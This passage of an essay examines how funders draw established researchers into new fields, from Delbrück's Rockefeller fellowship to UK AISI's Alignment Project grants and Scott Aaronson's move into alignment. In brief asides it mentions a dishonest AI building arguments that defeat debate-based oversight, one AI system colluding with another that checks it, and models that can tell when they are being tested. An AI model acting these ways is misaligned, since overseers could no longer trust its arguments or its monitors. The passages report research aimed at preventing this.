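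Max Delbrück, a theoretical physicist in Berlin, became the programme's most famous recruit. According to the National Academy of Sciences' *Biographical Memoirs* (1993), a university career in Nazi Germany required a certificate of "political maturity", and Delbrück failed to earn one in two sessions at an indoctrination camp. In 1937 the foundation offered him a fellowship he had not asked for, and he used it to learn fruit-fly genetics from Thomas Hunt Morgan's group at Caltech.

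This plan failed because Delbrück found the jargon of fruit-fly genetics too difficult to master in a reasonable time, even with help from two of Morgan's colleagues. Then he missed a seminar on bacteriophages, the viruses that infect bacteria, and went to ask the speaker, Emory Ellis, about it. Ellis showed him that a single virus on a layer of bacteria leaves a clear spot large enough to see. Delbrück thought this would allow simple experiments on "something like atoms in biology", and he asked to join Ellis.

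Ellis had the materials and techniques, and Delbrück, a physicist, had mathematics he could apply without first learning the rest of biology. One early problem was that some virus particles never produce a spot, so a count of spots understates the number of particles. Delbrück corrected for this with the Poisson distribution, which describes how often rare, independent events occur. Suppose equal volumes of a very dilute sample go into many tubes of bacteria, and 37% of the tubes stay free of infection. If the tubes received an average of *m* particles each, the share that received none is e^−*m*, so *m* is about 1. If the same volume spread on plates produces only 0.4 spots on average, then about 40% of particles make spots.

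The foundation had decided that Delbrück would work in biology, but he could switch from fruit flies to a virus and keep his funding. The host who helped him most was someone he met by accident, who worked in a subject with little literature to learn. This single case gives some support to the idea that young fields are easier to enter than mature ones.

It is harder to show that the money caused the move. Delbrück was 31, not yet senior, and had already written about the physics of genes with a geneticist in Berlin. He had no prospect of a career in Germany, so he would probably have left anyway, perhaps for a job in physics. The fellowship may have determined where he went and what he worked on more than whether he became interested in biology.

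Keeping Delbrück in the field took much longer than the fellowship lasted. Most of the other early phage researchers were gone: Martin Schlesinger died in 1936, Macfarlane Burnet changed field soon afterwards, and Ellis went back to studying tumours in mice after a year with Delbrück. Delbrück taught physics at Vanderbilt University during the war. In 1946 Manchester wanted him for a chair in biophysics, and Vanderbilt promised him whatever he asked for. That December, nine years after the fellowship, Caltech offered him a chair of biology, which "proved irresistible", according to the National Academy of Sciences memoir. He worked on phages until 1953, stayed in biology, and shared a Nobel Prize in 1969.

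### What the Rockefeller money caused

Historians disagree about how far Weaver's programme was responsible for molecular biology. Robert Kohler presents Weaver as an active manager of science who picked people and tools and helped build a new field out of scattered specialties. In a 1982 reappraisal, Pnina Abir-Am argued that the foundation mainly brought the instruments and authority of physics into biology, and that its importance to the new ideas had been exaggerated. She pointed to original proposals that it passed over, including a plan by Joseph Needham and others for an institute in Cambridge.

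The two accounts partly concern different things. Kohler's evidence is strongest on how the foundation changed the conditions of work, such as which laboratories had the equipment to study large molecules. Abir-Am's objection is strongest on where the ideas came from. Changing those conditions might be enough for a funder who wants a field to exist, but a funder who hopes that outsiders will rethink the field needs the programme to produce new ideas.

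Even individual careers are hard to attribute. Several physicists who entered biology after the Second World War had read Erwin Schrödinger's *What Is Life?* (1944), a book that drew on Delbrück's Berlin work. Francis Crick, trained as a physicist, made the move in 1947 with British public money. Two years later he joined the Cambridge group of Max Perutz, whom the Rockefeller Foundation had supported with a grant when few other funders would. Crick's move doesn't show that the foundation recruited him, but without its grant he might have had no such group to join.

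The programme also clearly failed to turn physicists into biologists at Niels Bohr's physics institute in Copenhagen, as Finn Aaserud documents in his history *Redirecting Science* (1990). In the mid-1930s Bohr, the chemist George de Hevesy and the physiologist August Krogh won Rockefeller support for biological research centred on the institute. The money helped to pay for a cyclotron, a machine that could produce radioactive isotopes. Hevesy used isotopes with great success to trace how substances move through living things, but most of the physicists used the new equipment for nuclear physics, which became the institute's main subject.

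Bohr was interested in biology, so the application was not simply a pretext. But the grant went to an institute whose members were free to work on the most exciting problem within reach, and in the late 1930s that was the atomic nucleus. The foundation got valuable biology from a chemist who already wanted to do it, and it also paid for a lot of physics. An alignment funder who buys computing equipment for a theory group could likewise get alignment work from a member who already wanted to do it, and also pay for a lot of the group's other research.

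### Neural networks in Canada

CIFAR supports long-running groups of researchers who keep their university posts. In 2004 it started the Neural Computation and Adaptive Perception programme, led by Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto. By then, most machine learning researchers had turned away from neural networks, which are programs that learn by adjusting the strengths of many simple connections. The group included Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio, along with neuroscientists and others interested in how brains and machines learn to see. CIFAR's funding was modest and went largely on bringing members together. Within about a decade neural networks dominated machine learning, and Hinton, LeCun and Bengio shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest award in computer science.

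The programme's three best-known members had worked on neural networks since the 1980s or early 1990s, so it did not move them into the subject, though people sometimes cite it as a case of patient funding that moved talent into a neglected field. CIFAR had also supported Hinton when he came to Toronto from the United States in 1987, but he stayed in the same field. The programme probably helped most by giving people in an unpopular subject regular contact with others who took it seriously, which made it easier for them to stay.

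A few meetings a year can help keep researchers in a small field, which can matter as much as recruiting them. Ellis and Burnet both knew how to work with phages, but both left phage research. A cryptographer who moves into alignment and finds nobody nearby to talk to has good reason to return to cryptography. Meetings also cost far less than the fourfold price that Myers estimated for even a short move.

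CIFAR's role is as hard to isolate as the Rockefeller Foundation's, because faster graphics chips and larger collections of labelled images also made neural networks work much better around 2012. Jürgen Schmidhuber's group in Switzerland made important advances without belonging to the programme. This suggests that the field would have revived without CIFAR, though perhaps later and with a smaller role for Canada.

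### The bets that people forget

Most of the scientists who won Nobel Prizes for work on genes and proteins in the 1950s and early 1960s had received Rockefeller money at some stage. This is weak evidence that the foundation chose well or that its grants helped, because a foundation that supports most of the good laboratories in a subject will have supported most of its prizewinners whether or not the money made a difference. It would be more useful to compare the share of all Rockefeller grantees who did important work in their new field with the share among similar scientists who had no grant.

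Survivorship bias is the error of judging a method only by the cases that lasted long enough to be remembered. Suppose a funder backs 20 neglected fields, each with a 5% chance of becoming important. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. If one does, historians will credit the funder with foresight, and few people will write about the other 19. CIFAR has run programmes since the 1980s on subjects ranging from cosmology to population health, and none of its other programmes has had a result as famous as deep learning.

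Funders use such stories to justify new programmes. In its latest call for Pivot Fellows, the Simons Foundation cites Marie Curie, who won Nobel Prizes in physics and chemistry, and Louis Pasteur, who went from studying crystals to studying microbes. When the Simons Foundation (2022) announced the first fellows, its president, David Spergel, said, "Scientists who move into new fields have had outsize impact." That is true of Curie and Pasteur, but the pivot penalty suggests that they were exceptions. The Simons Foundation's *From Fungi to Qubits, Pivot Fellows Share Findings in Their New Fields* (2025), an account of the second class of fellows, acknowledges that scientists' publications are cited less after a shift and gives the difficulty of moving as a reason for the fellowship.

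### A year with a mentor

The Pivot Fellowship pays for retraining more directly than any of the older programmes did. The fellow picks a new discipline and a mentor in that field, and the fellow and mentor apply separately. Schmidt Sciences' Polymath award, the other large current programme, gives much more money but leaves the learning to the recipient.

| | Simons Pivot Fellowship | Schmidt Polymath award |
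|---|---|---|
| Who can receive it | Faculty in science, mathematics, engineering or computing | Professors who received tenure within about three years |
| New field | The fellow's choice from a list of disciplines | The professor's choice, if it departs from earlier work |
| Time to learn | One year of leave on academic salary | No separate provision |
| Host | A mentor, who gets a $50,000 research fund | No separate provision |
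| Research money | $10,000 in the first year, then a chance of up to $1.5 million over five years | Up to $2.5 million over five years |
| Researchers chosen | 30 in four classes, 2022–2025 | 43 in six cohorts, 2021–2026 |

Simons Foundation's *Pivot Fellowship* (2026), the current call, requires the fellow's university to approve a full year of leave. During the leave the fellow has no teaching or committee work, and afterwards has a job to go back to. That job protects someone whose new work fails, as Manso's model recommends, but it also makes returning to the old field easy. The foundation considers the mentor's suitability as well as the applicant's record, and the mentor can spend the $50,000 on equipment, supplies or staff. The money gives an expert in the new field a reason to take on a beginner, and the expert can tell the beginner early when an idea is hopeless.

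The first two classes had seven fellows each (the foundation's 2022 announcement; Simons Foundation, 2023), and the later two had eight each. In the 2024 class (Simons Foundation, 2024), some fellows moved to fairly close fields and others to very distant ones. James Wray moved from the geology of Mars to comets from outside the solar system, while Linus Labik moved from porous minerals to planet formation. Three of the eight had at least one mentor at their own institution, so fellows do not always have to relocate to find a host.

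Most fellows whose work the foundation has described used their old methods in their new field. Axel Saenz Rodriguez, a mathematician, built a simplified model of a magnetic material and derived a formula for how its spin waves respond to a magnetic field. Alan Dorsey, who had studied quantum matter, applied similar mathematics to waves in the atmosphere near the equator. Wray used a spacecraft orbiting Mars to photograph an interstellar comet discovered during his fellowship. These examples, from the Simons Foundation's (2026) report on the fellows' April 2026 meeting, suggest that a year can be enough to find a problem in the new field that suits one's existing skills, a much smaller task than learning to do everything a specialist there can do.

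Natasha Blitvic, a probability specialist at Queen Mary University of London, has the fullest public follow-up of any fellow. Simons Foundation's *Pivot Fellow Natasha Blitvic Brings Math to Marine Microbiology* (2026) describes her year with Roman Stocker, a microbial ecologist in Zurich. Like Delbrück, she brought probability theory to a laboratory that already had the microbes and the experiments. She first built a model for analysing a field study of how microbes follow chemical signals. Other members of the group then brought her into their projects. She co-led one, which found that bacteria feeding on drifting particles can survive even in the open sea, where particles are scarce, because they gain so much from a chance encounter with one.

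Blitvic finished her fellowship in August 2025. In June 2026 she was writing up papers and had applied to lead a larger Simons collaboration in the same area. She called the fellowship "a huge kick-start" but said the hard work was only now beginning. This is good evidence that one mathematician was still interested in marine microbes ten months after her fellowship ended, but she had chosen the subject before applying for the fellowship and might have found another way into it.

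The foundation's accounts of the 2025 and 2026 meetings describe what fellows found but don't give the number who went on to work mainly in the new field or won a follow-on award. Some fellows may never have meant to leave their original field. Katherine de Villiers, a chemist who spent the year learning cell biology, said that she could now "legitimately collaborate" where chemistry meets biology. A count of fellows' papers by field five years later would show how many had moved for good and how many had added a second subject. Rejected applicants would be a reasonable comparison group because they had also chosen a new field and found a mentor willing to apply with them.

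The follow-on funding is now spread over a longer period and is less certain. When the Simons Foundation (2025) announced the fourth class, fellows were to be invited to apply for up to $1.5 million over three years. Under the 2026 call, they only "may be eligible" for the same sum over five years. The maximum has therefore dropped from $500,000 to $300,000 a year, but the longer term, which brings total support to six years including the training year, probably suits someone new to a field. A good mentor might also shorten the retraining, and the length of retraining had the largest effect on the break-even point in the worked example of Manso's model. But fellows have to win the second award after only one year, when they may have little to show.

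The training year costs much less than a research award. For a professor earning $180,000, the allowance and the mentor's fund would bring the cost to $240,000 before overheads, so one full Polymath award would pay for about ten people's training. A funder could then give larger grants to the two or three who had found good problems. This gives up some of the protection from early failure, but the funder doesn't have to guess in advance who will adapt.

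A cryptographer would have trouble using the Pivot fellowship to move into alignment, because computer scientists may apply but the new discipline has to lie within the natural sciences or mathematics. Two members of the first class trained in machine learning, though, and the 2026 wording might still allow a project that counted as mathematics. Having a mentor who works on alignment doesn't necessarily bring a fellow into the field either. Mark Crovella, a computer scientist at Boston University, now works mainly on the internals and alignment of language models. His fellow, the ecologist Wally Fulweiler, used the fellowship as she had planned, to learn data science for her research on estuaries, and sorted 122 coastal sites into four chemical types.

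### Polymaths who had moved before

The Polymath programme is closer to unrestricted funding, but it favours researchers who change direction. Stanford University's notice to its faculty describes an investment in individuals rather than projects, but also calls for "a clear and adventurous departure" from earlier work. HHMI lets its investigators stay in their existing fields. The Polymath money goes mostly to staff. University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Schmidt Science Polymaths 2026* (2025) gives three to four students or postdocs as an example of what the annual $500,000 can support. A professor can therefore hire someone who already knows the new field, which may be quicker than learning it but changes the professor's own knowledge less.

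Schmidt Futures, the Schmidts' earlier philanthropic organisation, named ten professors to the second cohort of Schmidt Science Polymaths, up from two in the first (Schmidt Futures, 2022). In 2024, six more joined the existing 21 (Schmidt Sciences, *Six Professors Named Schmidt Science Polymaths*, 2024). MIT reports that 117 people applied that year, so about one in twenty succeeded. Cohorts of eight followed in 2025 and 2026.

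Penn State's *Schmidt Science Polymaths* says that Polymaths must already have worked in areas "widely divergent" from their main field. Allon Klein, who won in 2026, began as a physicist, used theory to explain how stem cells behave, and retrained as an experimental biologist when theory could take him no further. Harvard Medical School's *Allon Klein Named 2026 Schmidt Science Polymath* (2026) quotes James Ricci of Schmidt Sciences on the new cohort: "Each of these researchers has already shown a real range and originality". Klein made his biggest move before the award. He will use the money to study, among other things, immunity in invertebrates, a topic that is new to him but still within biology.

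Another 2026 winner, Nicholas Bellono, studies how animals sense their surroundings and will now look for the molecules that allow different kinds of organism to live together. In *Nick Bellono Named 2026 Schmidt Sciences Polymath* (Hellmiss, 2026), he credits the new direction to the courage and "brute-force hard work" of people in his laboratory. If so, the laboratory had already put some effort into it before the award. The award may still let the work grow faster at a time when, Bellono said, traditional funding has become less certain.

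Schmidt Sciences has so far publicised the Polymaths' discoveries, which include new sensors and faster algorithms for analysing evolutionary trees. Nobody has compared the winners' later work with that of unsuccessful applicants. The first two recipients, chosen in 2021, should be finishing their five years of funding about now, and the ten from 2022 will follow next year. A study could soon check whether they kept working on the new subject after their funding ended, although with twelve people it could detect only a very large effect.

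*Eight Scientists named 2025 Schmidt Polymaths to tackle breakthroughs in new disciplines* (Schmidt Sciences, 2025) lists the topics the Polymaths chose, which include lab-grown brain tissue, the ageing of chromosomes and the shared history of life and the planet. Justin Solomon, a computer scientist at MIT, chose simulations for acoustics and climate. Damián Blasi, who studies the diversity of human languages and cultures, came closest to alignment with a project on how linguistic diversity affects large AI models. None of the eight chose alignment itself, although their funder wanted them to try something new and is interested in AI, and AI was constantly in the news that year. Schmidt Sciences funds work on AI safety through a separate call.

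## Grant programmes that seek newcomers to AI alignment

Funders who specifically want alignment research usually reserve money for it and invite people from other fields to apply. One of the largest such programmes is the Alignment Project, which the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) launched on 30 July 2025 with £15 million from governments, companies and philanthropies. For comparison, Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* estimates that Open Philanthropy had funded about $12 million of technical alignment and oversight projects the year before.

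The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) sought researchers from outside AI alignment from the start. The UK government's official notice, *The Alignment Project*, invites researchers who "may have never considered this topic before". Geoffrey Irving, AISI's chief scientist, also looked for them where alignment funders rarely advertise. In *UK AI Security Institute Alignment Conference*, Irving (2025) told users of Lean, a language for writing computer-checked proofs, that a core aim was to get more experts in complexity theory, other areas of theory and software verification working on safety. Irving invited them to a three-day conference in London, with some help towards travel. One reader asked in reply why complexity theory was on the list.

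UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports that the first round drew more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. AISI shortlisted 101 and funded 60, about one in thirteen applications. The winners came from only eight countries, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*.

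Grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million. By the time AISI announced the winners in February 2026, new partners had raised the fund to £27 million, or about £450,000 per project. At that average, the original £15 million would have covered about 33 projects. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* says the company's contribution did not influence the selection and paid for more of the proposals AISI had already vetted. AISI therefore seems to have had more proposals it liked than the original fund could cover.

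An application had a one in thirteen chance of success, so it was worth about £34,000 in expected funding, which is not much of an incentive to change direction. But the first stage asked for only about 1,200 words on the problem, the deliverables and the budget. Only shortlisted applicants had to write a full proposal, and by then they had a 59% chance of a grant, worth about £270,000 in expected funding. Asking for a short outline first is a sensible way to attract curious outsiders, because they can find out with little effort whether anyone in the field wants their idea. It also means that many of the 800 applications may have taken no more than an afternoon to write.

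### Questions for each discipline

Scientists mostly apply to calls close to their earlier work, so UK AISI tried to relate its call to their existing fields. AISI's *Our priority research areas* lists questions by discipline, roughly from the most theoretical to the most empirical, and advises readers to go straight to their own subject. AISI also welcomed proposals outside the list. The 11 areas in AISI's *The Alignment Project Research Agenda* include information theory and cryptography, computational complexity, economic theory and game theory, learning theory, and cognitive science. AISI deliberately chose areas that it thinks AI safety researchers underrate.

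Debate, a method that Irving and two colleagues proposed in 2018, shows why complexity theory is on the list. If one AI system claims that a computation of a trillion steps gives a certain answer and another disagrees, the first must say where the computation stood halfway through. If its opponent accepts that halfway point, the mistake must be in the second half, and if not, in the first. After 40 rounds of halving, only one disputed step remains. A human judge can settle the question by checking that step, even though the full computation is far too long to work through alone.

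This procedure fails when neither system can identify which half contains the mistake, and a dishonest system might deliberately construct an argument with this property. Complexity theorists have the tools to work out when this can happen and whether different rules would prevent it, and they could study the problem without training a language model.

For economists, the closest subject is mechanism design, the study of how to set rules so that people with their own interests and private information still produce the outcome the designer wants. Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT, two of its best-known theorists, won a grant with colleagues to apply it to AI. They also use information design, the study of what each participant should be allowed to know. In one part of the project, they model how an AI system's behaviour adapts to its users' preferences over time and what trade-offs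 result.

Another part concerns memory, which a developer can erase in an AI system but an employer cannot erase in an employee. Economists have long known that people who deal with each other repeatedly can sustain an agreement by punishing whoever breaks it, but only if they remember what happened. A developer who uses one AI system to check another might therefore erase their record of past dealings, so that they have no history on which to base collusion. Erasing memory could also make both systems worse at their jobs. Bergemann and Morris have studied such trade-offs for decades, and their grant lets them apply most of what they know to a new subject.

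### Training without friction

Eva Silverstein, a theoretical physicist at Stanford, came from a more distant field. Silverstein's project with Surya Ganguli, also at Stanford, is about optimisers, the procedures that adjust a model's internal numbers during training to reduce its errors. A standard optimiser behaves somewhat like a ball rolling downhill with friction. The ball loses energy and comes to rest in one of many valleys, and it is hard to predict which. Two models with equally low error may have settled in different valleys and behave differently in situations their training did not cover.

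Silverstein and G. Bruno De Luca developed an alternative called Energy Conserving Descent, which removes the friction. The ball can't get stuck in a high valley because it never loses energy, and the equations of motion make it spend most of its time at low points. Its position follows a known probability distribution, so researchers can calculate where it is likely to be.

The grant will pay for tests of the method at a meaningful scale, including a test of whether changing the attention blocks of a transformer, the usual design for language models, speeds up training. Silverstein and Ganguli will then examine whether predictability gives them any control over training, such as the ability to steer it away from simple, misaligned solutions and towards more complex, aligned ones. This last step is the most relevant to alignment, because the earlier work could produce a better optimiser,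 which would interest any AI developer, without making a model safer.

### Familiar names among the winners

AISI's announcement doesn't break down the 60 projects by the winners' home fields or previous alignment work. AISI and the winners' institutions have described at least ten of the projects in some detail. *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative* (Brooks, 2026) covers four in Canada, *MS&E faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees* (Stanford MS&E) covers two, and *ELLIS Institute PIs supported by UK government to research AI safety* (ELLIS Institute Tübingen, 2026) covers one.

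| Lead researchers | Main field | Project |
|---|---|---|
| LawZero, founded by Yoshua Bengio | Machine learning | An AI system in which one part proposes hypotheses and another checks them |
| Zhijing Jin | Machine learning | Game-theoretic guarantees for groups of AI agents |
| Sahar Abdelnabi, Maksym Andriushchenko, Jonas Geiping | Machine learning | Models that can tell when someone is testing them |
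| Benjamin Van Roy | Machine learning | A mathematical model of how training produces misalignment |
| John Duchi, with Van Roy and Ramesh Johari | Statistics | The data needed for AI agents to reflect honest human preferences |
| Linglong Kong | Statistics | Whether corrective training after deployment can be trusted |
| Bei Jiang | Statistics | Estimating the rate of very rare failures |
| Eva Silverstein, Surya Ganguli | Physics | Predictable optimisers |
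| Yonatan Kahn | Physics | Simulated particle data for testing how models learn |
| Dirk Bergemann, Stephen Morris | Economics | Mechanism and information design |

Of the ten publicised projects, four have a lead researcher who works mainly in machine learning, three in statistics, two in physics and one in economics. None is led by a cryptographer or complexity theorist, although both were requested in the agenda. These ten were chosen for publicity, so the other 50 may look quite different.

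Jiang's project is a good example of what an outsider can contribute. If a model fails dangerously once in a million requests, a developer who tests it 10,000 times has a 99% chance of seeing no failure. Statisticians have tools for estimating the odds of events too rare to observe, and Brooks reports that researchers who evaluate language models have made little use of them. Jiang can apply these tools without first learning how to build a model.

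Several of the winners were clearly not newcomers. Bengio had founded LawZero to work on AI safety, and Abdelnabi, Andriushchenko and Geiping already ran groups in Tübingen that worked on it. Ganguli had received funding from an earlier alignment programme, for which Open Philanthropy recommended about $15.7 million. Whether some others were newcomers depends on how broadly one defines alignment. Van Roy had published on learning from human feedback, which developers use to make chatbots helpful, and Jin had studied cooperation among language-model agents.

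Three of the four Canadian winners, Jin, Kong and Jiang, also hold Canada CIFAR AI Chairs, which fund AI researchers rather than specific projects. They were already fairly free to choose their topics but still applied to a targeted call. Perhaps the chairs gave them enough security to try something new and the call gave them a direction. Alternatively, the chairs may simply go to active researchers who apply for many grants.

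### Short grants with expert help

UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) records a question from a webinar for applicants about whether the money was an unrestricted gift or a contract. The terms are far from those of a gift. Under UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*, successful applicants sign a funding agreement and are paid monthly in arrears, provided that they report on their milestones. At the end, AISI uses a final report to check whether they have met all the agreed outcomes.

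AISI recommended four to six months for projects it funds directly, and six to 24 months for the programme as a whole. It wanted work to begin within about two weeks of the signed agreement. Another webinar participant objected that this left no time to recruit researchers, so any delay in hiring would use up project time. The Tübingen group received two years of support for five full-time researchers, while the Canadians received $165,000 for one year, with a possible second.

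Such terms suit people who already work on the subject and have a team. A newcomer who has to retrain could easily use up two years before producing anything. A theorist who needs no staff and can begin with familiar mathematics is much better placed than, say, a psychologist who has to hire programmers. The selection criteria have a similar bias. Applicants had to list up to five earlier outputs relevant to the proposed research, and AISI assessed whether the team had the necessary expertise and track record. A complexity theorist could list theorems about proof systems, but somebody from a more distant field would have fewer relevant outputs to list.

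The programme does much better on feedback. AISI assigned each shortlisted applicant a research sponsor, who spent four weeks helping them improve their proposal. A separate panel then judged it. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* also offers winners an alignment researcher to discuss ideas with throughout the project. This provides the early feedback that exploration depends on in Manso's model. For example, a sponsor can point out that a problem is already solved, or that a model's assumptions rule out the case that matters.

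In February 2026 the UK government said that a second round of AISI funding would open that summer. AISI has since said that applications are closed and that it is unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, though it expects to offer other academic grants. This is a serious problem for newcomers on one-year grants, whose first alignment results may arrive just as the money runs out. They would then have to compete for general funding with little track record in alignment, or return to their old field.

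### Who picks the topic elsewhere

Other alignment funders also tend to choose the area and let researchers propose projects within it. Open Philanthropy's $15.7 million went to projects on interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), forecasting risks and improving human feedback. Most recipients were academics already working on machine learning. In 2025 Open Philanthropy opened a larger call for proposals, offering about $40 million across 21 research areas and asking for only 300 words at the first stage. Some areas were theoretical, but most involved experiments on language models.

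The US National Science Foundation's Safe Learning-Enabled Systems programme, which Open Philanthropy helped to fund, focused on a more traditional engineering problem. Applicants had to explain how they would use mathematical or careful experimental evidence to show that a whole system containing a learned component was safe. NSF announced $10.9 million of awards in 2023, several of them for work on robots and other autonomous machines. Researchers in control theory and formal verification had studied the safety of such machines for years, so they could apply without changing their research much. Their results may or may not carry over to a language model whose goals nobody can write down precisely.

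Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency has drawn on the same community. Its Safeguarded AI programme supports Nobuko Yoshida and Dave Parker, two established Oxford computer scientists who work on formal verification. The University of Oxford (2025) says they will use probabilistic models to give quantitative guarantees for AI systems that run business processes. This work is fairly close to their existing research, which is probably why they could move into it quickly.

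OpenAI used its 2023 Superalignment Fast Grants more openly to recruit newcomers. The company offered $10 million, in grants of $100,000 to $2 million for academic laboratories, non-profits and individuals, and required no earlier experience in alignment. It promised decisions within four weeks of the February 2024 deadline. Quick decisions make a new field easier to enter, but grantees would still need someone to read their results a year later. In May 2024 OpenAI dissolved the Superalignment team, so grantees lost the specialists who had set the agenda.

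Some funders choose narrower problems. The AI Safety Fund issued calls on biosecurity, cybersecurity, the evaluation of AI agents and synthetic content. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists 11 recipients of more than $5 million in total, including Apollo Research, an existing AI safety organisation. Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) gives an open-ended list of suggested directions, but offers its support as up to $50,000 in credits for the company's model-training service. These credits are useful to researchers who already run experiments on language models, but almost no use to a theorist who wants a term free from teaching.

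Schmidt Sciences funds both projects and people. Its AI safety programme announced $10 million for 27 projects in 2025, before the larger call on trustworthy AI in 2026. Its AI2050 programme awards senior fellowships to researchers it selects for work on a list of hard problems. The list includes safety, but also the use of AI in science and AI's effects on the economy.

| Programme | Who picks the topic | Terms |
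|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Fund | The funder names a problem, the researcher proposes a project | Over $5 million for 11 grantees |
| NSF Safe Learning-Enabled Systems | The same | Project grants, $10.9 million in 2023 |
| Alignment Project | The funder sets a field with suggested questions | £50,000 to £1 million, up to about two years |
| Open Philanthropy's 2025 call | The same | About $40 million for 21 areas |
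| Superalignment Fast Grants | The same | $100,000 to $2 million |
| Schmidt Sciences' 2026 call | The same | Up to $1 million, or $1 million to $5 million and above, for one to three years |
| Thinking Machines Lab | The same, for models with public weights | Up to $50,000 in credits |
| AI2050 senior fellowship | The fellow, within the programme's list of problems | Three years for the 2025 fellows |

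None of these awards is unrestricted. The AI2050 fellowship comes closest, since an experienced computer scientist could use it either to move into alignment or to study AI and employment. The other programmes ensure that their money goes to safety research by funding nothing else. As a result, we can't use their records to estimate how many researchers would choose alignment if they could spend the money on anything.

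Few programmes target senior people in a particular profession. cleverhack's *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (2026) lists one, M3, a paid fellowship for senior security professionals, alongside Anthropic's residency. An experienced security engineer may have no university post or publications, and would have trouble with an application that asks for research outputs.

### From applications to lasting moves

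Some of the more than 800 applications probably reflected new interest in alignment. Others came from existing alignment groups, researchers who apply to every suitable call, and people who relabelled work they would have done anyway. Even a newcomer who wins a grant may publish two papers and return to their old subject.

Suppose newcomers lead 30 of the 60 projects. If ten of them would have started alignment work without the grant, and half of the other 20 are still doing it five years after the money ends, the programme has caused ten lasting moves. At an average of £450,000, the newcomers' grants cost £13.5 million, or £1.35 million per lasting move. These numbers are invented, and the programme also pays for research that may be worth the money on its own. But a recruiter needs to know the number of lasting moves, which could be far lower than the 800 applications.

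A funder should define "newcomer" before counting how many it has attracted. One reasonable rule would count a lead researcher as a newcomer if they had written no more than one alignment paper in the five years before the application deadline and had never held an alignment grant. Allowing one paper would include researchers who had tried the subject once. A stricter rule that allowed no papers would give a lower count, and the funder should publish both counts.

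Alignment papers are hard to identify by keyword. A search for "alignment" would miss a useful theorem from 2015 that doesn't use the word, and would include papers that use it only in an added paragraph on AI safety. Two specialists could independently classify each researcher's papers from the abstracts and methods, without knowing who had won a grant. Their rate of disagreement would show how unclear the boundary is. They should include preprints and conference papers, because much alignment research never reaches a journal.

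The same specialists could measure what share of each newcomer's work was on alignment every year until five years after the final payment. For a two-year grant that began in early 2026, the measurements would run until 2033. The share matters more than whether the person has published anything on alignment, since one alignment paper a year from somebody who writes ten is a side interest. New students' thesis topics would be an earlier sign, because a professor who plans to leave a field is less likely to take on a doctoral student in it.

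Such a follow-up would still need a comparison group, and the 41 shortlisted applicants who did not get a grant from the Alignment Project are a promising one. They had also proposed alignment work and received four weeks of help with it. If about half of each group were newcomers, the comparison would be between about 30 winners and 20 others. The margin of error on the difference in the shares still in the field would be about 28 percentage points, so chance could explain a gap between 60% of the winners and 40% of the others. Pooling several programmes would help, as would a lottery among proposals that the panel rated about equally.

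Funders could get a rougher answer much sooner by looking at Open Philanthropy's earlier recipients, some of whom received their grants several years ago. One of them, Ganguli, has received a second alignment grant, which suggests continued interest. A specialist could read the others' recent papers in a few weeks.

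## Senior researchers who moved into alignment, and what moved them

Scott Aaronson, Yoshua Bengio, Boaz Barak, Nicholas Carlini and Jacob Tsimerman were all established researchers before they worked on the safety of advanced AI. Most alignment grant programmes are too recent to show which researchers will stay in the field, but public records show roughly when each of these five became interested in it and when they first received funding for that work.

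### A question from blog readers

Aaronson, a complexity theorist at the University of Texas at Austin, made his name in quantum computing. He had known since about 2005 that some people feared advanced AI, but he doubted that anyone could do anything useful about it yet. In 2022 readers of his blog asked what would get him to work on alignment. He replied that he would need "an actual potentially-answerable technical question" on which he had an unusual angle, and that money wasn't the main issue. He added that he had a terrible record of working on things because he felt he should. Jan Leike, who worked on alignment at OpenAI, read the exchange and wrote to ask whether he was serious.

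That June, Aaronson announced in *OpenAI!* that he was taking a year's leave to work for OpenAI, mostly from home, while keeping 30% of his time for his quantum centre and students. He expected to return to quantum computing afterwards. He had become more optimistic about alignment partly because systems such as GPT-3 made it possible to test ideas, and partly because a former student, Paul Christiano, had helped lay the foundations of a mathematical theory. He also admitted that he had waited until recent advances let him defend the subject to critics.

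Aaronson's year at OpenAI became two years. In May 2024, he described himself in *Openness on OpenAI* as a temporary contractor without equity. The two people who had recruited him had resigned, and OpenAI was breaking up their team. He planned to turn part of his academic work towards alignment and apply for grants. Open Philanthropy's grant came the following year, and Good Ventures lists it at $1.65 million over three years. When he announced it in *Theoretical Computer Science for AI Alignment … and More*, he already had two PhD students and several undergraduates working on alignment. The grant therefore helped him stay in alignment and build a group, but it wasn't what brought him into the field. He was also applying for grants in quantum computing, so he has added alignment to his earlier subject rather than replacing it. *Theory and AI Alignment* reports that he was recruiting postdocs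 to start in autumn 2026.

Aaronson's best-known work at OpenAI is a way to watermark text. A language model gives each possible next word a probability, *p*, and normally picks one at random according to those probabilities. In his scheme, a secret key and the preceding words determine a number, *r*, between 0 and 1 for each candidate, and the model picks the word with the highest *r* raised to the power 1/*p*. Suppose "cat" has a probability of 0.8 and an *r* of 0.5, while "dog" has a probability of 0.2 and an *r* of 0.9. Their scores are 0.42 and 0.59, so the model writes "dog". Across many keys, the model still picks "cat" 80% of the time, so readers notice no difference, but the chosen words tend to have high values of *r*. Anyone with the key can detect this pattern in a long enough passage.

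OpenAI never deployed the watermark, partly because it feared losing customers. Google DeepMind adopted something similar, and in August 2026 Anthropic announced that it was watermarking Claude's output with a descendant of Aaronson's scheme. Aaronson (2026) writes in *Anthropic's LLM watermarking* that he never published a paper on the scheme because the field had moved on by the time he sat down to write one. A study like Hill and colleagues', which tracks moves through publications and citations, would therefore miss his most widely used contribution. But watermarking does more to limit misuse of AI than to align it, so it is weaker evidence that complexity theory has helped with alignment.

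### Two years before the donations

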